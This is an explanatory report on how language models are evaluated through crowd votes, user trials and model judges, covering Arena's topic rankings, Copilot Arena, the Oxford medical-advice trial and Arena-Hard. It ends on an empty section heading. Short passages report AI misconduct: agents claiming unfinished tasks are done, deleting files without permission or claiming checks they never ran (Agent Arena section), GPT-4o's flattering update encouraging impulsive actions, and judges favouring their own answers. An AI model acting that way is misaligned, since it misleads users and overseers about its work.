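The city's public overview now rates more than 30 models on categories including accuracy, honesty, bias, energy use and cost, and no model is best at everything. These categories reflect the board's priorities more than the users', because the team used the chatbot survey mainly to check that nothing crucial was missing. The overview shows accuracy as coloured marks from one to five instead of raw scores, but the gap in context remains because those scores still come from 100-question Dutch versions of MMLU and another general benchmark.

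Ordinary users may hardly notice the differences that leaderboards record. In a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between the top three platforms. Satisfaction also depends on things like price and app design, so this result doesn't show that the underlying models are equally good.

### What Arena's visitors ask about

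Arena's own votes can be used to check whether a general ranking gives a good shortlist. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?*. They used language models to sort the prompts into 400 narrow topics, grouped these into 53 broader ones and corrected the groupings by hand.

About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. Reiter says very few people use models for mathematics, but it accounted for about 6% of the prompts, according to Arena's own labels. Some of the visitors who sent those prompts were probably just testing the models. Visitors asked 205 times, with small variations, how many r's are in "strawberry".

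More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Visitors still picked a winner for 79% of these, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues regard many of these choices as arbitrary because the answers often barely differed, although some visitors may have preferred a warmer reply. The greetings make up less than 1% of the votes, so they can't have moved the overall ranking much.

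The ranking changed a good deal between topics. For each of the 53 topics, the team calculated the rank correlation between the models' order on that topic and their overall order, where 1 means the two orders are the same. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance and servers, but only 0.76 for quick facts, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing.

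None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three of them were in the top five for data processing. A company that shortlisted only the overall top 20 would therefore have missed three of the five best models for that task. The same approach would have worked well for servers.

Some of these changes are due to chance. An average topic has about 2,560 judgements, which gives each model roughly 70 decisive votes and leaves its win rate uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. But chance is unlikely to explain why three models from one company all moved up. The clearest change for a single model is that of MiniMax-M1, which ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

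Even a ranking for the right topic may not measure what a builder needs. Jung and colleagues selected mathematics prompts with a definite answer, had two language models mark the replies, and kept the 2,143 prompts on which the markers agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and visitors chose the right one only 74% of the time. When both replies were right, visitors still picked a winner 56% of the time, presumably because of style. A company that needs correct answers would do better to check them directly than to rely on the ranking.

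Votes don't reliably indicate whether a model stays neutral, either. In 81 decisive votes on prompts about political or historical disputes, at least one answer took a side. Answers that took a side won 54% of these votes, which is consistent with an even split. A public body that wants a neutral chatbot would have to test for neutrality separately.

### Changing the weight of each topic

When rankings differ by topic, the overall order depends on how common each topic is. Suppose visitors prefer model A to model B on 70% of software prompts but only 45% of all others:

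| | Software | Everything else | Overall share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer model A to model B | 70% | 45% | |
| Mix of prompts on Arena | 30% | 70% | 52.5% |
| Mix of prompts at a company | 10% | 90% | 47.5% |

As with census weights, each overall share is a weighted average. On Arena, A's share is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45 = 52.5%, so A ranks higher there, but B ranks higher at the company. The two models tie when software makes up a fifth of the prompts, and A ranks higher above that share. A company that knows whether software makes up more or less than a fifth of its prompts can therefore choose between the models without an exact count.

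Jung and colleagues built a tool that does this with the Arena votes. On the left of the screen, the user selects topics from a tree, removes irrelevant subtopics and gives extra weight to important ones. The ranking on the right updates immediately and shows each model's win rate on each topic in a coloured cell. Clicking a cell shows the prompts behind it.

Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried the tool in 45-minute sessions. They included AI engineers, a credit analyst, a security consultant, a lecturer and graduate students. Each had to choose the most suitable of ten models for a task from their own work or one supplied by the researchers.

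One participant had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they selected. Another, choosing a model for mathematics teaching, kept only topics at high school and early undergraduate level. They noticed that MiniMax was poor at comparing decimals but considered this minor, because students could probably compare decimals themselves. Two others used the tool's option to double a topic's weight.

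Splitting votes into narrow topics leaves few for each model. With 400 topics, the average model appears in only about 13 judgements per topic. One participant ignored a 100% win rate for the model Kimi because it was based on so few votes, and another combined related topics to get a larger sample. The tool also ranks models by win rate instead of Bradley–Terry score, so its rankings don't account for the strength of a model's opponents.

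The sessions show that practitioners can use such a tool and that it sometimes changes their minds, but nobody then compared the chosen models in a real product, so it is unknown whether anyone chose a better one. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or an incomplete understanding of the task. Someone could also keep adjusting the weights until a favourite model comes first. Whatever the weights, the votes come from Arena's visitors, whose tastes may differ from those of other groups, such as older users.

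### A ranking for each person

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, estimated a separate ranking for each voter. They used a 2023 release of Arena votes covering 20 models and 13,383 users, and kept the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They scored the models from each person's votes alone, then compared the resulting ranking with the overall one, counting only the models that person had judged.

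The rank correlation between a user's own ranking of models and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. With Bradley–Terry, it was below 0.1 for 57% of users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for choosing a model.

The votes are too few to support that conclusion. These users asked 59 different questions on average. If each question led to one vote, a typical user judged each of the 20 models about six times, and the least active judged each only two or three times. With six votes, the standard error of a model's score is about 140 points on Arena's scale, even if the opponents' scores are known exactly. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points and everyone shared the average taste, noise alone would keep the correlation between personal rankings and the overall one below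 0.6.

The Bradley–Terry result is more likely to come from the method working poorly with so little data than from a difference in taste. If a language model wins all three or four of its contests, for example, the Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes best when that model's score is infinitely high. The Elo method used the same votes, and its result shows that they partly agree with the overall ranking.

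These results don't show that people share the same tastes. A fairer test would split each person's votes in two and check whether the halves agree with each other more than with the overall ranking. That would require far more votes per person, since it takes about 1,050 decisive votes to establish which of two models a person prefers when one wins 55% of the time, and the most active user in the study asked only 380 questions.

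Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict a person's ranking from the topics and style of their prompts, which would require fewer votes. They trained the system on 97 users and tested it on the other 18. Its average error in predicting Elo scores was 35% lower than the error from giving everyone the average ranking. This figure is probably too favourable, because the team used results from the same 18 people to choose the system's design.

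### Letting stakeholders set the weights

Jung and colleagues' tool has each user choose the weights. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes estimating them from surveys instead. The proposal, called H-Bench, uses conjoint analysis, a market research method. Respondents choose between hypothetical models, such as a very accurate but slow one and a faster one that makes more mistakes. Their choices show how much accuracy they would give up for speed.

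H-Bench turns these trade-offs into a weight for each measure, combines the weights of different groups, and uses the combined weights to add up a model's results. It also allows for links between measures and updates the weights as people's needs change. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which its designers set all the weights.

H-Bench is only a theory so far, and at least one step needs more work. Waggoner measures how much a group cares about accuracy by adding up the values the group attaches to each level of accuracy. But in conjoint analysis those values are commonly set to add up to zero, which would give every measure the same weight. The usual solution is to take the difference between the highest and lowest values instead.

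The surveys also cannot determine how much weight each group's preferences should get. In Amsterdam, someone would still have to decide how to weigh the preferences of the city's nine experts against those of the 429 chatbot users who wanted something else.

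## Trials and product data: whether preferred answers help users

Amsterdam's chatbot users told the city that they wanted accurate answers. Neither a survey nor a preference vote can show whether a particular model would leave them better informed. To find out, researchers have to give people tasks and check the results.

### Users and outside readers

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,015 sessions in which paid workers used one of four models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and AI21 Labs' Jumbo. The five tasks were chatting about a social situation, answering quiz questions, solving crosswords, correcting summaries and writing metaphors. People who had not used the models also judged the summaries and metaphors.

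On summaries, users and outside readers favoured different models. Users corrected drafts written by the models. They changed drafts from TextDavinci, a large model trained to follow instructions, by about 12 words on average, and drafts from TextBabbage, a smaller model from the same family, by about 16. But outside readers judged 89% of TextBabbage's drafts consistent with the original document, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's.

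Both verdicts may be right. TextBabbage copied long passages from the document, and a copied passage is unlikely to contradict its source but may still be a poor start for a summary. The system also showed each model the user's earlier corrections. Users noticed, as the readers could not, that TextDavinci's drafts needed less editing as a session went on, while TextBabbage's needed more.

In the crossword study, users' ratings of how helpful a model was did not reliably match how well they solved the puzzles. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but with it they filled in significantly more letters correctly on only one, and they did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that users found fluent, confident answers helpful even when they were wrong. TextBabbage, for example, named the United States as the winner of the 2018 football World Cup.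 Nobody solved the puzzles without a model, so the results cannot show whether using any of the models was better than working without one.

In the quiz, by contrast, TextDavinci's users both rated their model the most helpful and scored highest, answering 69% of questions correctly, compared with 48% to 54% for the other models' users. All four models are long out of date, so the study's results matter now only as evidence that users' ratings of a model and their performance with it can diverge.

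### Votes in a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved the pairwise comparison into the code editor VS Code. As a developer types, an extension shows two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other, from different models. The developer presses tab to accept the upper one or shift+tab to accept the lower one, and the extension counts each acceptance as a vote. It puts the suggestions in random order and waits until both are ready so that the faster model gains no advantage.

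In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, or about 390 for every vote. A developer who likes neither suggestion keeps typing and casts no vote. The ranking therefore covers only the cases where at least one suggestion was good enough to accept, and does not measure how often a model was useless.

The ranking of models in the editor had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general one. Its correlations with three static coding benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. Chi and colleagues attribute the differences between rankings to the tasks. Every request in the editor includes existing code, and most ask the model to fill a gap in it. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts include code, and 2.6% ask the model to fill a gap.

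That is plausible, but ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about zero to 0.9. Five of the ten models were also close in strength, so some of them may have swapped ranks by chance.

The ranking also partly reflects the team's own engineering. Chat models normally write from beginning to end and were bad at filling gaps, so the team told them to repeat some of the surrounding code and then trimmed the repeats. On a separate test, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56% to 73% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's from 7% to 49%. A company that wrote different instructions might get a different ranking.

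Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley ran the project and let users decide how much of their code the team could see. The team published the software and a small set of examples that two of its members had checked for private information, but held back most of the users' code. Outsiders can therefore run the same extension with new developers, but cannot show new judges most of the original suggestions.

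Accepting a suggestion also doesn't prove that the code worked. The median vote took seven seconds, and the developer may have deleted the code a minute later. Running the code first, as voters can in *BigCodeArena* (2025), would catch some failures. According to *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), the SWE-chat project tracks whether code written by an AI agent remains in the version that the developer commits.

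### Votes in consumer apps

In *Inclusion Arena*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) did something similar in two apps: Joyland, where people chat with fictional characters, and T-Box, which offers tools for everyday problems. During conversations, the app occasionally shows replies from two or three unnamed models and prompts the user to pick the best. By July 2025 this had produced 501,003 pairwise comparisons from 46,611 users. About 98% came from one app, whose conversations averaged nine turns, so it was almost certainly Joyland.

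Wang and colleagues compare how well a single score per model fits their own votes and Chatbot Arena's, and do not compare the two rankings model by model. They find fewer signs of cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in their own votes and credit this to real use. But a narrower range of uses could have the same effect, because Chatbot Arena covers many topics and its ranking differs between them.

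The team also removed comparisons in which a model declined to answer, so a model that often refuses would not rank lower for it. But a refusal is a failure to the user, and in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered ratings more than any other fault.

The platform and its apps control the data. The research group Inclusion AI built the platform, and the ranking appears on a website of the payments company Alipay. An app may drop models that do not suit it, and Wang and colleagues planned to release only part of the votes. Nobody else can repeat the study without access to the apps.

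### From votes to finished work

Arena now has a ranking, Agent Arena, that doesn't use pairwise votes. Users submit whole tasks, such as fixing a program or preparing a document, and the site assigns a model at random and records what happens. By 13 August 2026, it had covered 49 models in 1.79 million sessions (Arena, 2026). It also lists the average cost per task for each model. Pairwise votes don't capture this cost, which matters to anyone building a product.

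Since an update in November, the index has combined four signals, which Arena describes as follows:

- how often users confirm that the task is done
- how often they praise the work and how often they complain
- how often a correction leads to a fix that they accept
- how often the model's commands fail through its own error

Models are assigned to users at random, so a difference in these signals comes from the model and not from the kind of person who chose it. Copilot Arena and Inclusion Arena could show only which of two outputs people picked. But the first three signals still depend on what users notice. An agent sometimes leaves part of a job undone and presents it as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may well confirm that the task is done.

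Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index in October 2026, based on 90,000 sessions, to compare how reliable the models are. Arena reports that even leading models sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran.

*Closing Keynote* (Chiang, 2026) puts the company's store of such records at 700 million traces, or logged interactions. Wang et al. (2026) took a more open approach in *Computer Agent Arena*, an academic project on agents that operate a computer, and released the platform, code and collected data.

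### The Oxford trial

A randomised trial can check the result against a standard that does not depend on the user's opinion. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine that they had the symptoms described in a short scenario, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

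The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Alone: names a relevant condition | Alone: picks the right level of care | With a participant: mentions a relevant condition |
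|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants did much worse than the models. In every group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group gave the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of its answers named one.

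The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between models and people in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists five has more chances to be right. The gap is smaller for the level of care, which allows only one answer and on which the models alone averaged 56%.

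In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Two people described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would normally ask about such details, because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

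The trial also gives direct evidence that people can like a model without benefiting from it. Afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions, although they had named relevant conditions less often. The other two groups did not differ from the control group in their willingness to recommend them. The control group had not just used a model, so its answers may reflect a more general opinion, but a survey of GPT-4o's users would still have given a misleading picture of how much it helped them.

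With 600 answers per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 9 percentage points in the level of care, so it may have missed a smaller benefit or harm. The participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it better. The models date from 2024. Newer ones know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether this helps their users.

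### Simulated patients

Replacing the participants with a model would make such a trial much easier to repeat. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 61% of conversations and choosing the right level of care in 57%. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

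More importantly, simulated patients were a poor guide to which scenarios real participants would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher on the level of care and no higher on the conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios for each model. Exam questions were no better a guide. On some topics, a model answered more than 80% of the medical licensing questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the answers from people using it were right.

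Evaluations of coding agents now also use simulated users. *SWE-Together* (2026), from Meta, rebuilds 109 programming tasks from recorded sessions and has a model play the original user, giving feedback when the agent needs it. Anyone can run the same session with a new agent. This simulated user follows a real user's goals, so it may be more faithful than Oxford's simulated patients, but only a comparison with real users could confirm that. *PersonaCodeBench*, which tests agents on simulated users with set personas, also acknowledges the need for such a comparison.

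### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Oxford participants had no influence on the models they used, but users' ratings of a commercial product can shape its model. An update to GPT-4o shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week, and began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update that made the model overly flattering and agreeable. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that this happened because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because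 the update included several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests of the new version looked good. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in a live comparison. In such tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and how much people use the product. The results suggested that users liked the new version.

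Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand, however, were concerned about its tone and style or felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process. It had to choose between a few experts' unease and positive results from users, and it went with the user results, which it later called the wrong decision.

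Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After watching the first two days of use, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

This is a strong objection to relying on user feedback alone to evaluate models. Users' approval had helped to train the model and was then the main reason to release it, so the test was unlikely to detect a fault that users approved of.

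OpenAI noticed the problem partly through user feedback after the launch, so the episode does not show that users' reactions are worthless. Someone who enjoys one flattering answer may also tire of them within a week. Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people prefer flattery at all. Neither account includes figures from the live comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the preference was or whether some groups of users disliked the update from the start.

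OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to take hands-on testing more seriously and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when live comparisons look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring this should catch faults that eventually annoy users, but not faults they never discover. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong advice to stay at home instead of seeking care, and happens to recover, may remain satisfied with it for years.

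### Repeating the tests

The Oxford team paid the trial's 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, far less than an evaluation with specialist graders would cost. The trial also needed seven doctors and a working chat system, and the team replaced 111 participants after technical faults. The results appeared in print 16 months after the last participant finished, by which time developers had released newer models.

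Repeating the study with new models would be easier because the team published the scenarios and the code. Detecting a 5-point difference in the level of care between two models would take about 2,060 answers per model, or £2,300 per model in pay if every participant gave two answers. But the published scenarios may be in later models' training data, so a careful team would have doctors write new ones.

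Collecting votes from a product's users costs little in payments, but it requires a product that people want to use. Copilot Arena averaged about 258 votes per pair of models over three months, roughly enough to detect a 60% preference. Detecting a smaller preference would require many more developers or much more time.

A company with its own product can measure preference and benefit in the same trial. The hotel chain with a booking assistant could randomly assign guests to one of two models, ask them to rate the conversation, and then check whether the right reservation was in the system. If one model gets 80% of bookings right and the other 82%, the chain would need about 8,100 guests per model to detect the difference reliably. It would also learn whether guests give higher ratings to the model that makes fewer mistakes. If they don't, it should stop using those ratings to choose between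 models.

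## Validation studies: replacing human judges with models or adjusted benchmarks

Few developers can run a trial with thousands of users every time they change a model. The most common way to reduce the cost is to collect human preferences once and then imitate them. Researchers can have a model judge the answers instead of a person, or use a formula to reweight an existing benchmark until its rankings match people's. They validate these substitutes by comparing the results with human preferences, most often votes from Arena.

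### How a model judge works

Any capable language model can act as a judge. A typical pairwise evaluation runs as follows:

1. The model under test answers a fixed set of prompts. A baseline model, the same for every model tested, has already answered them.
2. The judge receives a prompt and both answers, without the models' names, and instructions on how to compare them.
3. The judge picks A, B or a tie, or scores each answer from 0 to 10. Some evaluations have it write its own solution first.
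4. The program shows the judge the same answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts conflict, it records a tie.
5. The program turns the verdicts into a win rate or a Bradley–Terry score, sometimes after correcting for length and formatting.

Swapping the order is worth the extra expense. When Han and Kim (2026) tested five current judges this way in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, between 11% and 22% of verdicts changed.

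The length correction adds terms for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula, and estimates how many points each is worth. Suppose an answer twice as long wins 57% of the time between equally good models, an advantage of 50 points. A model that leads by 70 points with answers twice as long would then keep a lead of 20. But longer answers may really be better, as they often were in the lawyers' comparisons, and the correction would then remove part of a deserved lead.

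### Arena-Hard-Auto

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) built Arena-Hard-Auto, the best-known early test of this approach, starting from 200,000 Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and technical accuracy. The team kept prompts with at least six and drew two from each of 250 topics.

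GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's 500 answers twice, once in each order. The 1,000 judgements per model cost about $20, or 2 cents each, compared with about £2.50 for a decisive judgement from an ordinary paid participant.

In a direct test, the length correction removed the advantage of more detailed answers. Without the correction, telling a Llama 3.1 model to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the original 41.7.

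Li and colleagues report 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena's human ranking for difficult English prompts, after correcting both for style. Agreement with Arena's ranking for all English prompts, without the style correction, was 90.9%.

The 90.9% average probably excludes pairs of models that were too close to call. By the paper's definition, a pair scores zero if either ranking cannot separate the two models with confidence. Arena-Hard-Auto separated only 87.4% of pairs, so the average could not have exceeded 87.4% if every pair had been counted. Kendall's tau, which the paper also reports, covers every pair. Its value of 0.80 means that about 19 of the 190 pairs among the 20 models were in the wrong order.

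The result also depended on the judge. Agreement was 90.9% with GPT-4 Turbo, 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus, and 91.5% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined. All these models are now obsolete, but developers still use the benchmark's design.

### Agreement on the order and on single answers

A judge can rank models correctly without knowing which answers people prefer. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60 of 100 prompts. A judge also picks A on 60 prompts, but chooses them without regard to what people thought:

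| | People prefer A | People prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 36 | 24 |
| Judge prefers B | 24 | 16 |

The judge ranks A first by the same margin as people do, but it agrees with them on only 52 prompts, the number expected by chance. A judge that picked A every time would also rank the models correctly.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 0 in this example and 1 for perfect agreement. If the judge had matched people on 70 of the 100 prompts, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that on MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

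Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, compared eight model judges with human voters on Arena battles among 55 models. Agreement on individual battles was low, with a kappa of 0.15 to 0.23, but the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.87 to 0.98. The low kappa may not matter to someone who only wants to know roughly where a model stands, because errors on single prompts tend to cancel out.

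The judges' scores differed from the human scores by 28 to 63 points on average, mostly because they placed strong models too high and weak ones too low. This error matters more to someone who needs to know how far apart two models are than to someone who only needs to rank them. Kargi and Salinas attribute it to the calculation treating narrow and clear wins alike. If a judge scores model A slightly above model B on nearly every prompt, A gets a very large lead, even if people would be almost evenly divided.

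The remedy is to turn the difference between the judge's two scores into a probability, so that 9 against 8 counts as a likely win and 8 against 2 as a near-certain one. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points. Arena's top ten spans 26 points, so an error of that size is still too large for most comparisons between leading models.

### Where judges and people part ways

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* to find out which tasks suit a model judge. The 2025 version covers 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-judged items and tests 11 models. For most datasets, the team gave the models the human judges' original instructions plus a request to answer briefly. It wrote its own instructions for the rest.

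GPT-4o's agreement with human judges was high on whether an answer followed instructions, with a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary examples, but 0.58 on examples designed to mislead the judge. Agreement was much lower on safety. On one set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, worse than chance, while individual people reached 0.27 against the combined human verdict. On medical safety, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01.

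Some models refused to judge sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the team replaced these invalid responses with random ones. Random responses would pull kappa towards zero but not below it, so the negative kappa reflects real disagreement.

Where judges used a rating scale, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also detect. The models also agreed with people less on machine-written text than on human-written text, which suggests they may be less reliable for evaluating other models. But the datasets also differed in task, so the source of the text may not be the cause.

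JUDGE-BENCH did not test pairwise comparisons, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. JUDGE-BENCH also notes that a model and a person may agree because they share a bias. If both trust a confident tone, they can miss the same factual errors and still have a high kappa. The same caution applies to ReproNLP's use of models to check repeated human studies.

### Current judges

In a November 2026 study, Han and Kim tested current judges on pairwise votes. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and had five judges reassess 4,000 Arena battles from 2025 between nine models. The table shows how many of the 36 model pairs each judge ranked in the opposite order to the voters. The last column covers the 23 pairs on which the voters had a clear preference.

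| Judge | Kappa on single battles | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 | Clear preferences that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim had predicted that the rankings would hold up despite low agreement on single battles, and for two judges they did. Luna's ranking was close to random, possibly because the team had turned off Luna's reasoning.

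The kappa values are low partly because the sample left out battles that voters had called a tie, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Individual votes are also noisy. When the team behind JudgeArena, a software package for model judges, voted on 200 saved battles, their kappa with the original voters was only 0.2.

The cheaper Claude model matched Arena's voters better than the two stronger ones did, but that does not make it a better judge. The voters sometimes chose a wrong answer to a mathematics question over a correct one, so a judge that gives more weight to correctness would agree with them less. Han and Kim mention this possibility but did not test it.

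A well-matched judge needs few verdicts to identify the voters' favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite did so reliably with 25 battles per pair on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed at least 50 on eight of them. A badly matched judge may never identify the favourite, because more verdicts reduce noise but don't remove the judge's own preferences. With up to 100 battles, Opus failed to settle on the voters' choice for eight pairs and Luna for 16. All 23 pairs had human margins of at least 0.10, so the study provides little evidence about models as close as today's leaders.

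Adding a second judge, a common check, caught only some of the errors. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on every pair, including the one they both got wrong.

Some of the disagreement is related to which companies made the models. Opus and Sonnet ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while voters ranked it seventh. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, warn that such measurements can confuse bias with ability, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. That would not explain why Haiku rated Claude models lower than voters did. All five judges also rated Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than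 voters did, so a French arena that replaced its voters with any of these judges might have ranked a different model first.

### Why judges' scores are hard to reproduce

A model judge should make replication easy because anyone can rerun it at any time. Han and Kim had models judge 500 battles three times each. Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times on every battle, and even Luna did so on 81%. Results are less stable when part of the evaluation changes. Kargi and Salinas point to Arena-Hard's leaderboard, where changing the judge cut Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79.0% to 49.1% and moved it from second place to eighth, although the published error ranges were about 2 points either way.

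*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026) lists changes to the main benchmarks. The first version of Arena-Hard compared models with an early GPT-4 and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The second has new prompts and uses answers from o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash as baselines. Its software uses GPT-4.1 as the judge by default, but its official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. Two teams could therefore both report an "Arena-Hard score" after using different prompts, baselines and judges. OpenAI is also retiring GPT-4o, which several benchmarks relied on, and a company can change a hosted judge without telling anyone.

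The baseline and prompts affect a model's win rate even when the judge stays the same. Using one judge and one set of instructions, Lushtaku and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3.5-9B won 81% of comparisons on the first version of Arena-Hard and 50% on the second. The wording of the judge's instructions had less effect in their tests. Translating the instructions into Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese changed win rates by no more than two percentage points.

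JudgeArena runs four of these benchmarks through the same software and records the judge, its settings, the software versions and a digital fingerprint of the instructions. It also supplies settings for judges whose weights are published and so can't be withdrawn. The cheapest, Gemma 4 31B, costs about 25 cents per 1,000 judgements and agreed with Arena's voters as well as any judge the team tested. However, when the team used it to compare eight models, they showed it each pair of answers in only one order.

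The records can be used to trace an old result, but they do not make it comparable with other results. JudgeArena uses scores where some of the original benchmarks used a verdict, so its figures do not match the published leaderboards. Lushtaku and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could keep changing the settings until a favourite method looks good.

### A judge trained on Arena's votes

A developer can train a judge to predict how particular people vote instead of using a general model as the judge. Arena did this for AutoEval, which it introduced in July 2026 to score new models before enough votes arrive. Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes to give any answer a single score. AutoEval takes real prompts and saved answers from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and converts the difference between the new and saved answers' scores into a fractional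 vote. It then combines these votes with the human votes on other models and calculates a ranking in the usual way.

Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it only on models released later. The rank correlation between its scores and the eventual human scores was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. It also predicted text votes 8–10% more accurately than general judges such as GPT-5.

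This is the best evidence that imitation can work. The reward model could tell Arena's first-ranked model from its tenth, but not which of two models is better when they are 2 points apart. Arena also still has to collect votes. It calls human preferences "a moving target" and says the reward model has to keep up with them, which fits the finding that voters grew harsher over time. Arena replaces the provisional scores once enough people have voted.

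### Reweighting an existing benchmark

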